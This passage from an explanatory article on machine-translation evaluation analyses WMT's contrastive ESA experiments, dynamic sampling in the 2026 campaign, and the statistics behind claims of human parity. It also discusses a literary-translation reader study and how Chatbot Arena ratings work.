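| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.8 s | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

The two difference columns show the mean absolute error in points, so lower is better. To measure stability, Zouhar and colleagues ranked the systems using random subsets of 10% to 90% of the data and calculated how well these rankings matched the ranking from all the data. A value of 1 would mean they always matched.

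Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three outputs per screen, the setup that took the least time and had the smallest difference between raters and the highest stability. When asked how many outputs they could handle at once, three raters said three, two said two and one said four.

The difference between raters fell by 3 points when the number of outputs rose from one to three, which is more than the margins of error can explain. But raters didn't become more consistent with themselves. Their two scores for a repeated translation differed by 9.7 points with one output and 10.5 with three, a change within the margins of error (about 1.5 and 1.9 points). With two outputs, the scores differed by 14.1 points, which is clearly worse. There is no obvious reason why two outputs should make raters less consistent when four do not, so the combination of raters and documents may have affected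 these results.

### Better guidelines or better comparisons?

A smaller experiment separated the effect of the new guidelines from the effect of comparing translations. Raters judged four translations, including a human one, using either the old ESA or cESA. In both cases, they saw only one output at a time.

| | Old ESA | cESA with one output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per segment | 151.0 s | 167.3 s |
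| Errors marked per segment | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Difference between raters | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Difference for the same rater | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Stability | 0.964 | 0.962 |

Raters agreed more with each other under cESA, although they had used ESA before but not cESA. They also marked more errors and took 11% longer. Their consistency with themselves hardly changed. Stability was slightly lower in Zouhar and colleagues' results, although they write that it improved. cESA changed the guidelines, the tutorial and the scale at the same time, so we can't tell which change helped. The raters preferred the new scale, rating its 5-point steps 3.8 out of 5 and the old slider 3.3.

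The new guidelines and interface reduced the difference between raters by 2.5 points, and showing three outputs reduced it by 3.0. We can't add these numbers because the two experiments used different raters and systems. With the same protocol and one output per screen, raters took 167.3 seconds per segment in the small experiment and 77.8 in the large one, so the choice of raters and systems can matter far more than the screen layout.

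### Where the time goes

Scoring twelve versions of the 97 segments would take about 25 hours with one output at a time (77.8 seconds each) and about 17 hours with three (53.7 seconds each). But raters who saw three outputs also marked about 21% fewer errors, as well as taking 13% less time per marked error. Together, these differences account for the 31% saving. With two outputs, the time per marked error rose slightly, from 40.5 to 42.2 seconds, so all of the saving came with the drop in the number of errors marked.

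We would expect the opposite if finding a mistake in one translation helped raters find it in the others. The result also contrasts with that of Song and colleagues, whose raters marked shared errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. Perhaps seeing alternatives showed raters in this experiment that some unusual wordings were acceptable, so they made fewer false marks. Or they may have read each translation less carefully because the screen showed more text. The experiment had no independent list of the real errors, so it can't show which explanation is right.

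The time saved also varied by type of text. With three outputs, the time per segment fell from 81.1 to 43.0 seconds for news and from 100.3 to 71.3 for videos, but for social media posts it barely changed, from 55.4 to 55.7.

### Are the scores absolute?

Zouhar and colleagues describe cESA scores as absolute, so that organisers can average them without a statistical model. If the scores are absolute, they should not depend on the number or quality of the other translations on the screen.

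The same translation appeared on different screens alongside different translations, which allowed a direct test of how the others affected its score. Its position on the screen made almost no difference. Its score fell by 0.2 points on average when the other translations were more similar to it, and by about half a point when they were better. The effect was largest with three outputs, where a translation scored 1.4 points lower when the others had a higher average quality.

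These effects are small compared with the 18.7 points between the best and worst systems in that layout, but six of the nine gaps between adjacent systems in the ranking were smaller than 1.4 points. Zouhar and colleagues deal with this by choosing the outputs for each screen at random, so that every system appears beside a similar mix of strong and weak ones. Ranking campaigns needed the same precaution against unequal opponents, although there the opponent directly determined whether a system won or lost.

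The number of outputs on the screen seems to matter more:

| | 1 output | 2 outputs | 3 outputs | 4 outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algharb | 80.1 | 86.2 | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.4 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| CommandA-MT | 76.5 | 82.2 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| Human translation | 75.5 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude-4 | 76.1 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 78.4 |
| Laniqo | 58.0 | 68.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
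| Average of all ten | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 76.8 |

All ten averages rose by between 5.0 and 10.7 points when the number of outputs went from one to two, although the translations were the same. Laniqo, the weakest system, gained the most, rising from 58.0 to 68.7. Under the guidelines, the lower score means "acceptable", with substantial revision needed, and the higher one means "good", with only light proofreading needed.

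Stronger neighbours lower scores, so they can't explain the increase. Average scores were higher where raters marked fewer errors. Raters marked the most errors and gave the lowest scores when they saw one output, and marked the fewest and gave the highest scores when they saw two. Comparing outputs could have caused this. But no rater saw the same document in two layouts, so the raters who judged a document with two outputs may have been more lenient than those who judged it with one. Random assignment should balance such differences in a large experiment, but 38 documents and a small group of raters may not be enough.

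The gap between the best and worst systems' average scores also fell by 17%, from 22.4 points when raters saw one output to 18.7 when they saw three, while the difference between raters fell by 15%. Raters therefore disagreed about as much as before relative to the gaps between systems, which may be why stability rose only from 0.802 to 0.813. The evidence that showing three outputs saves time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes each score more informative.

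The human translation rose from fifth place when raters scored one output at a time to third when they scored three side by side. It went from 1.0 point behind CommandA-MT to 3.2 points ahead. Each average comes from about 194 scores. If these are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of this 4.2-point change is about 2.9 points, so the change could be due to chance. The human translation was also third with four outputs, which makes a real effect somewhat more likely. A possible explanation is that human translators make bolder choices, which look like mistakes until a rater sees how literal the alternatives are.

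cESA averages are thus comparable when raters see the same number of outputs and a similar mix of systems. The experiment doesn't support comparing averages from different layouts.

### WMT's plan for 2026

In March 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced a new contrastive protocol for that year's campaign. People would also judge every system, whereas WMT had previously used automatic metrics to exclude weak ones. WMT later made an exception for obviously broken systems. To keep the evaluation affordable, the organisers planned to use dynamic sampling, showing raters weaker systems less often as results came in.

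The plan didn't specify a formula, but three of the organisers helped to write a paper with several possibilities. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, start by having raters score every system on the same few items. After that, one of their methods chooses the next system to score with a probability proportional to 1/rank, and updates the ranks as scores arrive. With ten systems in a settled order, 1,000 further scores would be divided like this:

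| Current rank | Dynamic sampling | Equal shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 341 | 100 |
| 2 | 171 | 100 |
| 5 | 68 | 100 |
| 10 | 34 | 100 |

The leading system's average becomes much more precise, and the last system's less so. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues prove that this division is the best one if mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most (they weight each system by 1/rank²) and every system's scores vary equally. The second condition doesn't hold in practice. The method also keeps scoring the leader even when its lead is no longer in doubt. They therefore propose an alternative that chooses the system for which one more score would most increase confidence in the ranking, again with more weight on the top places.

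Dynamic sampling leaves the systems with scores for different texts, so their averages are not directly comparable. Suppose system A scores 60 on a hard text and 80 on an easy one, while system B scores 55 on the hard text and then drops out. Their averages are 70 and 55, although B was only 5 points behind on the text they shared. The paper estimates how difficult each text is and uses this to fill in the missing scores. Judging by A's scores, the second text is 20 points easier, so B would probably have scored 75 on it. That raises B's average to 65, which is 5 points behind A's.

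Combining dynamic sampling with cESA could also make it less random which systems' translations appear side by side. As weaker systems drop out, the best ones appear together more often, and a translation scores slightly lower when shown beside strong ones. The best systems' average scores would then be a little too low compared with those of systems that raters judged mainly at the beginning.

### What the 2026 campaign found

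WMT (2026) held its conference in Budapest on 28 and 29 October. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* opens with the organisers' findings paper, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

Kanojia and colleagues analysed the scores that WMT released. Their figures cover 16 language pairs and are a participating team's calculations, not the official ranking. In the release, 383 raters marked 561,481 errors, about half of them major, and no rater contributed more than 3.8% of the work. For 19% of the combinations of segment and system, the release has more than one set of scores.

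Human translations were available for six of the 16 language pairs. Those written from scratch came first, whether segments or documents counted equally. Those made by correcting machine output came eighth by segment and second by document. The corrected translations had fewer marked errors per segment than the ones written from scratch (0.81 against 1.22) but slightly more major errors (0.36 against 0.30).

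These rankings are only a rough guide, because raters judged the systems on different but overlapping sets of texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on documents that contained only text but 74.7 on those with videos or screenshots, so a larger share of the latter would lower a system's average. Kanojia and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each pair of systems only on texts for which raters had scored both translations.

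They also checked whether differences between raters had distorted the comparison of their entry with the human translations. When the same rater scored both, their entry was 6.4 points behind the translations made from scratch and 5.1 behind the corrected ones. When different raters scored them, the gaps were 5.3 and 6.2 points. Differences between raters therefore explain little of the gap, at least for this entry.

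The change of method also affected developers of automatic evaluation systems. In one WMT 2026 task, these systems had to separate translations with errors from those without, using cESA scores as the standard. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, point out that nobody could know in advance whether these scores would match the ESA scores of earlier years. A cut-off that worked well on the 2025 data might be wrong for 2026, so they looked for a system whose results would depend less on the exact cut-off. The English–Japanese experiment partly links the two years because it used translations from the 2025 campaign, but it covers only one language pair, and its average scores changed with the number of outputs on the screen.

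## Which claims about a system's ability each protocol can support

People usually want more from an evaluation than a list of systems in order. A museum wants to know whether it can publish a translation, and a developer wants to know whether a year's work has paid off. Here are five common claims about a system A, from weakest to strongest, and what relative ranking (RR) and direct assessment (DA) can do for each:

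| Claim | RR | DA | What else it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters prefer A to B | Yes | Only indirectly, since A can have the higher average but lose on most segments | Enough different texts and comparable opponents |
| A is better by a stated amount | No, only how often A wins | Yes, in points on the raters' scale | A margin of error, and the same raters and texts for both systems |
| A is good enough for a use | No | Only if the scale describes that use | A standard set in advance, and the share of outputs that fail it |
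| A has improved since last year | Only if raters compare both versions, or compare each with the same fixed systems | Only if the same raters score both versions | The same instructions, and texts of equal difficulty |
| A equals a human translator | Not from a tie alone | Not from a tie alone | A limit on how large a difference would still count as equal, good human translations, original source texts, and expert raters who see the context |

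### Good enough for a use

A ranking can't show that a system is good enough, because the best of five useless translations still ranks first. A high average score doesn't show it either. Translation C of the museum sentence reads well and needs only one correction, but it would keep people away on public holidays, when the museum is open.

The museum needs a standard that fits the use, such as wrong information in no more than 1% of segments, and a sample large enough to test it. If raters find no such error in n segments, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so the museum needs about 300 segments with no errors. If raters find one segment with an error, the sample must contain about 475 segments.

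The sample must also resemble the texts that the system will translate. Until 2018, WMT used the same articles in both directions, so about half of the Chinese sentences in a Chinese–English test were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and systems usually score higher on it. For the 2017 and 2018 campaigns, Graham and colleagues found average differences ranging from 1.7 points for Russian–English to 18.0 for English–Latvian. The two halves contained different articles, which may explain some of the difference. Still, whether a system passes a threshold could depend on which half of the test is used.

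### Parity from a missing difference

Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They defined human parity as the lack of a statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations. They added that parity in this sense doesn't mean a system makes no mistakes, and that the result might not hold for other languages or types of text.

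Bilingual crowd workers used direct assessment to score translations of single sentences against the Chinese source. The best system, Combo-6, averaged 69.0 out of 100. The professional translations that Microsoft had commissioned averaged 68.5, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This result means that the scores are compatible with equal quality, but they may also be compatible with a real difference, as another entry in the study shows. Microsoft had also commissioned translators to correct Google's output, and the team evaluated these corrected translations alongside the others in three rounds, using the same sentences each time. In the second and third rounds, the corrected translations did not differ significantly from Combo-6, so they had parity by the team's definition. When the team pooled all three rounds, which gave it more scores for the same translations, the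 corrected translations were significantly worse (67.3 against 69.0).

With this definition, a team is more likely to find parity if it collects less data. An equivalence test avoids this by requiring evidence that any difference is small. Researchers first choose a margin, such as 2 points, and conclude parity only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2.

Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, found that Microsoft's main result came from only 181 different sentences, with nine scores for each translation. Suppose the difference between the machine's score and the human's varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is then 20/√181, or about 1.5 points, and the 90% interval for Combo-6's lead runs from −1.9 to 2.9. These data would support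 equality within 3 points but not within 2. If the two were really equal, a test with a margin of 2 points and a power of 90% would need

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 20² / 2² ≈ 1,080 sentences

The margin also needs a justification, because an average difference of 2 points could come from slightly clumsier wording throughout or from losing 60 points on one sentence in thirty.

### Two re-evaluations by ranking

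Two research groups soon re-evaluated the same translations using ranking. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between Combo-6 and the human translation, with ties allowed. The study used only articles by Chinese writers, and the raters judged both isolated sentences and whole articles. Raters who judged adequacy saw the source, and those who judged fluency saw only the English.

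| Quality judged | Unit | Human better | Tie | Machine better | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | Sentence | 41.4% | 9.1% | 49.5% | 0.244 |
| Adequacy | Article | 52.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% | < 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 51.0% | 17.3% | 31.7% | < 0.01 |
| Fluency | Article | 49.5% | 28.5% | 22.0% | < 0.001 |

Some mistakes are visible only in a whole article. In one six-sentence article, Combo-6 translated the same app's name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

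A significant result for articles and a non-significant one for sentences don't prove that context made the difference, so we need to compare the two results directly. Excluding ties, raters preferred the human translation for adequacy in 86 of 189 sentence judgements (46%) and 104 of 178 article judgements (58%). That increase is significant if all the judgements are independent (p ≈ 0.01). The increase for fluency, from 62% to 69%, is not significant (p ≈ 0.16). More than one rater judged each text, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these p-values suggest.

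Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had raters rank three translations of each sentence: the human one, Combo-6's and Google Translate's. The raters worked through 49 documents in order and could see the source sentences before and after the current one. Two were professional translators and three were language technology researchers. These are the TrueSkill scores:

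| Original language | Raters | Human | Combo-6 | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | All five | 1.939 | 1.199 | −3.144 |
| English | All five | 0.772 | 1.059 | −1.832 |
| Chinese | Two translators | 2.247 | 1.197 | −3.461 |
| Chinese | Three researchers | 1.324 | 0.940 | −2.268 |

For texts originally in Chinese, the human translation was significantly ahead of Combo-6 among all five raters and among the translators alone. The difference was not significant among the researchers, or for texts originally in English.

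The gap between the human translation and Combo-6 was 1.05 for the translators and 0.38 for the researchers. Toral and colleagues think it was smaller for the researchers because they overlooked subtle differences. But latent scores also move closer together when raters disagree more, and the researchers did disagree more (kappa was 0.130, compared with 0.254 for the translators). The researchers' scores for the human translation and Google were also closer together. As a share of that distance, the gap between the human translation and Combo-6 was 18% for the translators and 11% for the researchers, a smaller contrast. With only five raters, individual taste could explain much of this remaining difference.

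### Did the change to ranking matter?

Both groups changed more than the protocol, so neither study alone can show what made the difference. Graham, Haddow and Koehn later repeated the evaluation with DA and crowd workers, but used only articles originally in Chinese and showed the sentences in order. Here are the results of all the evaluations, using adequacy for the study by Läubli and colleagues:

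| Protocol | Raters | Context | Original language | Human significantly ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DA | Crowd workers | None | Half Chinese, half English | No |
| RR | Translators | None | Chinese | No |
| RR | Translators | Whole article | Chinese | Yes |
| RR | Translators | Neighbouring source sentences | Chinese | Yes |
| RR | Researchers | Neighbouring source sentences | Chinese | No |
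| DA | Crowd workers | Sentences in order | Chinese | Yes |

Ranking was neither sufficient nor necessary to reveal a difference. Translators who ranked isolated sentences for adequacy found none, while crowd workers using direct assessment found one once they had context and original Chinese texts.

The source texts explain much of the original tie. Graham and colleagues divided Microsoft's own DA scores by original language:

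| Original language | Sentences | Human | Combo-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The near-equal averages combine higher ratings for the human translations on texts originally written in Chinese with higher ratings for the machine on texts that were already translations. With only 92 sentences, the human lead isn't significant in the test Graham and colleagues used, though Toral and colleagues found it significant with a regression model.

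In the repeat evaluation, Graham and colleagues collected scores for about 900 different sentences from each version. The human translation averaged 80.3 and Combo-6 averaged 76.5, a significant difference. The workers also scored whole documents, and the averages were 78.9 and 76.0. This difference was not significant, because there were only about 110 documents per version. Combo-6 therefore met Microsoft's definition of parity on the document scores but not on the sentence scores.

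Graham and colleagues also criticised the two ranking studies for small samples and low agreement between raters. The criticism is fair, but both problems mainly make real differences harder to detect, so they are more serious when the result is a tie. Läubli and colleagues found a difference despite these problems, although a small study can exaggerate the size of a difference.

Ranking therefore probably explains little of the change in results. Original texts and context seem to have mattered more. The evidence on expertise is mixed, because crowd workers also found the human translation better in the last evaluation.

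### Which human translator?

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, ordered a second professional translation of the Chinese articles from another agency, which edited it heavily for fluency. Professional translators then compared whole articles for adequacy:

| Comparison | First better | Tie | Second better |
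| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First human translation and Combo-6 | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Second human translation and Combo-6 | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| First and second human translations | 64% | 9% | 27% |

The two professional human translations differed more from each other than either did from the machine translation by Combo-6. The system was significantly worse than the first human translation but not significantly worse than the second, so by Microsoft's definition it matched only the second.

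Translations with similar results can also contain different kinds of mistakes. A bilingual member of the team checked 150 sentences from the second human translation and 150 from Combo-6's. Words were missing from 69 of the human translation's sentences and 56 of Combo-6's, while 52 of the human translation's sentences and 85 of Combo-6's contained wrong words.

The same person found at least one error in 118 of Combo-6's 150 sentences (79%). Microsoft's own analysts had checked 500 of its sentences using nearly the same error categories, and their figures imply that at most 26% contained any error. Their sample included texts originally in English, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so a reported error rate depends heavily on who looks for the errors.

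### The claims from WMT 2019

At WMT 2019, a system from Facebook scored significantly higher than the human translation for English–German, and the two shared a cluster for English–Russian and German–English. WMT had stopped using translated source texts by then. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, repeated these comparisons using relative ranking on about 300 sentences per direction. The raters, who could consult the whole source document, were either professional translators or people who knew both languages well but had no translation experience.

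This is how often each group preferred the human translation, leaving out ties:

| Direction | Translators | Non-translators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English–German | 51% | 46% |
| English–Russian | 55% | 56% |
| German–English, translation 1 | 60% | 22% |
| German–English, translation 2 | 48% | 27% |

The results for English–Russian were significant in both groups, and Toral rejected parity. For English–German, neither group had a significant preference. Toral therefore rejected the claim that the machine was better than the human translator but accepted parity. Accepting parity repeats the mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence of equality. The translators preferred the human version in 222 of 432 judgements, which gives a 90% interval of 47.4% to 55.3%. The interval extends slightly above 55%, so it doesn't show that the true figure is within 5 points of an even split.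 The real uncertainty is probably greater, because both translators ranked the same sentences.

For German–English, the result again depended on which human translation the machine's version was compared with. The translators significantly preferred translation 1 to the machine's version, but had no significant preference between the machine's version and translation 2. WMT had used translation 2 as the reference and scored translation 1 against it. Translation 2 was closer in wording to the machine's version (a BLEU score of 35.9) than to translation 1 (21.9), which may have helped the machine. The very low figures for non-translators in this direction come from one person.

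A system can tie with human translators overall and still fail badly on a few segments. Graham, Federmann and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level*, collected at least 15 DA scores for each translation of 540 segments per direction. For English–Russian, the machine averaged below 50 and the human above 50 on 12 segments, and the reverse never happened. In one of the 12, about migrant children being detained, the machine wrote that they were delayed. Its translation scored 2.1, and the human one scored 64.8.

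Losing 60 points on 12 of 540 segments would lower a system's average by only 1.3 points, so comparing averages could easily miss these failures. A ranking would also obscure them, because it would record them as 12 ordinary losses. DA can reveal them, but only with enough scores for each segment.

### Expert error marking and recent campaigns

In 2021 Freitag and colleagues found stronger evidence that the protocol can change the result. The official crowd-based rankings for WMT 2020 had placed some machine translations above human ones. When professional translators marked errors under MQM with the whole document in view, every human translation scored better than every machine translation, for both English–German and Chinese–English.

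Expertise was probably not the only reason MQM separated human and machine translations so clearly. When professional translators gave the same outputs simple scores from 0 to 6, the separation was much less clear. The size of the MQM gap depends partly on how many points the formula deducts for each type of error, but having to find specific errors may still reveal problems that an overall impression misses.

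Recent campaigns haven't settled whether machine translation has reached parity with human translation. Human translations written from scratch had the highest average score in the 2026 data, but the human translation ranked third to fifth of ten in the contrastive ESA experiment on WMT25 texts. Most of the WMT25 texts were deliberately difficult, so results from that campaign might not hold for easier ones.

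### Readers who find a translation "fine"

Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked the same 15 keen readers to score English translations of recent novels, say which they preferred and guess which came from a machine. The readers judged the openings of 15 French, Polish and Japanese novels, each opening about 8,000 words long. They saw the published human translation and one from a system that used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to translate and revise the text. Two people read both versions of each opening, and at least a day later they compared them in passages of about 300 words.

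| Task | Result | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a version after reading both openings | 19 of 30 chose the human one | 0.148 |
| Choose between matching passages | 522 of 772 choices favoured the human one | 0.006 |
| Rate each version as a published translation, from 1 to 5 | The odds of a higher rating were 4.0 times as high for the human one | 0.007 |
| Say which version came from AI | 17 of 30 were right | 0.585 |

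The choices between whole openings would show parity by Microsoft's definition. But the 95% interval for the share preferring the human version runs from 44% to 80%, so the true preference could be slightly for the machine version or strongly for the human one. The result for the passages was clearer because there were many more judgements and readers could compare the wording directly.

Readers' failure to identify the machine translation doesn't show that the two translations are equally good either, since people can prefer one without knowing who wrote it. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers thought the version they preferred was the human one. Their belief about who wrote it may have influenced their preference, or the other way around.

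In the ratings, readers were fairly or very willing to continue with the machine version in 54% of cases, compared with 66% for the human version. These ratings support the claim that many readers find such translations acceptable, which we couldn't conclude from the preferences alone.

A publisher would still have to check each book, because the share of passages for which readers preferred the machine version ranged from 4% for one novel to 88% for another. The result may also not extend to other languages. In a small test with translations of two books into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, five readers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages.

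### Chatbot leaderboards

The best-known chatbot leaderboard uses pairwise votes, much like WMT's old rankings. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena, visitors type a question and read answers from two unnamed models. They then vote for the better answer or call it a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and converts the latent scores to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

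P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of votes that aren't ties, and a lead of 10 points means about 51%.

These ratings support the claim that the site's visitors prefer one model to another on the questions they ask. They don't show how much better the preferred model's answers are, or whether that model is good enough for a particular job. Voters can say that both answers are bad, but the ratings count this as a tie, as they would if both answers were excellent.

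The ratings can show progress if an old and a new version of a model are both on the leaderboard, because the gap between their ratings predicts which one visitors would prefer. A rating of 1,400 has no meaning by itself, because only the gaps between ratings matter.

The leaderboard also can't show that a chatbot is as good as a human expert, because it includes no answers from experts. If the site added answers from doctors or lawyers, the result would depend on whether voters could recognise a good answer. In Toral's German–English comparison, both professional translators thought the human translation was better than the machine's, but the one rater without translation experience strongly preferred the machine's.
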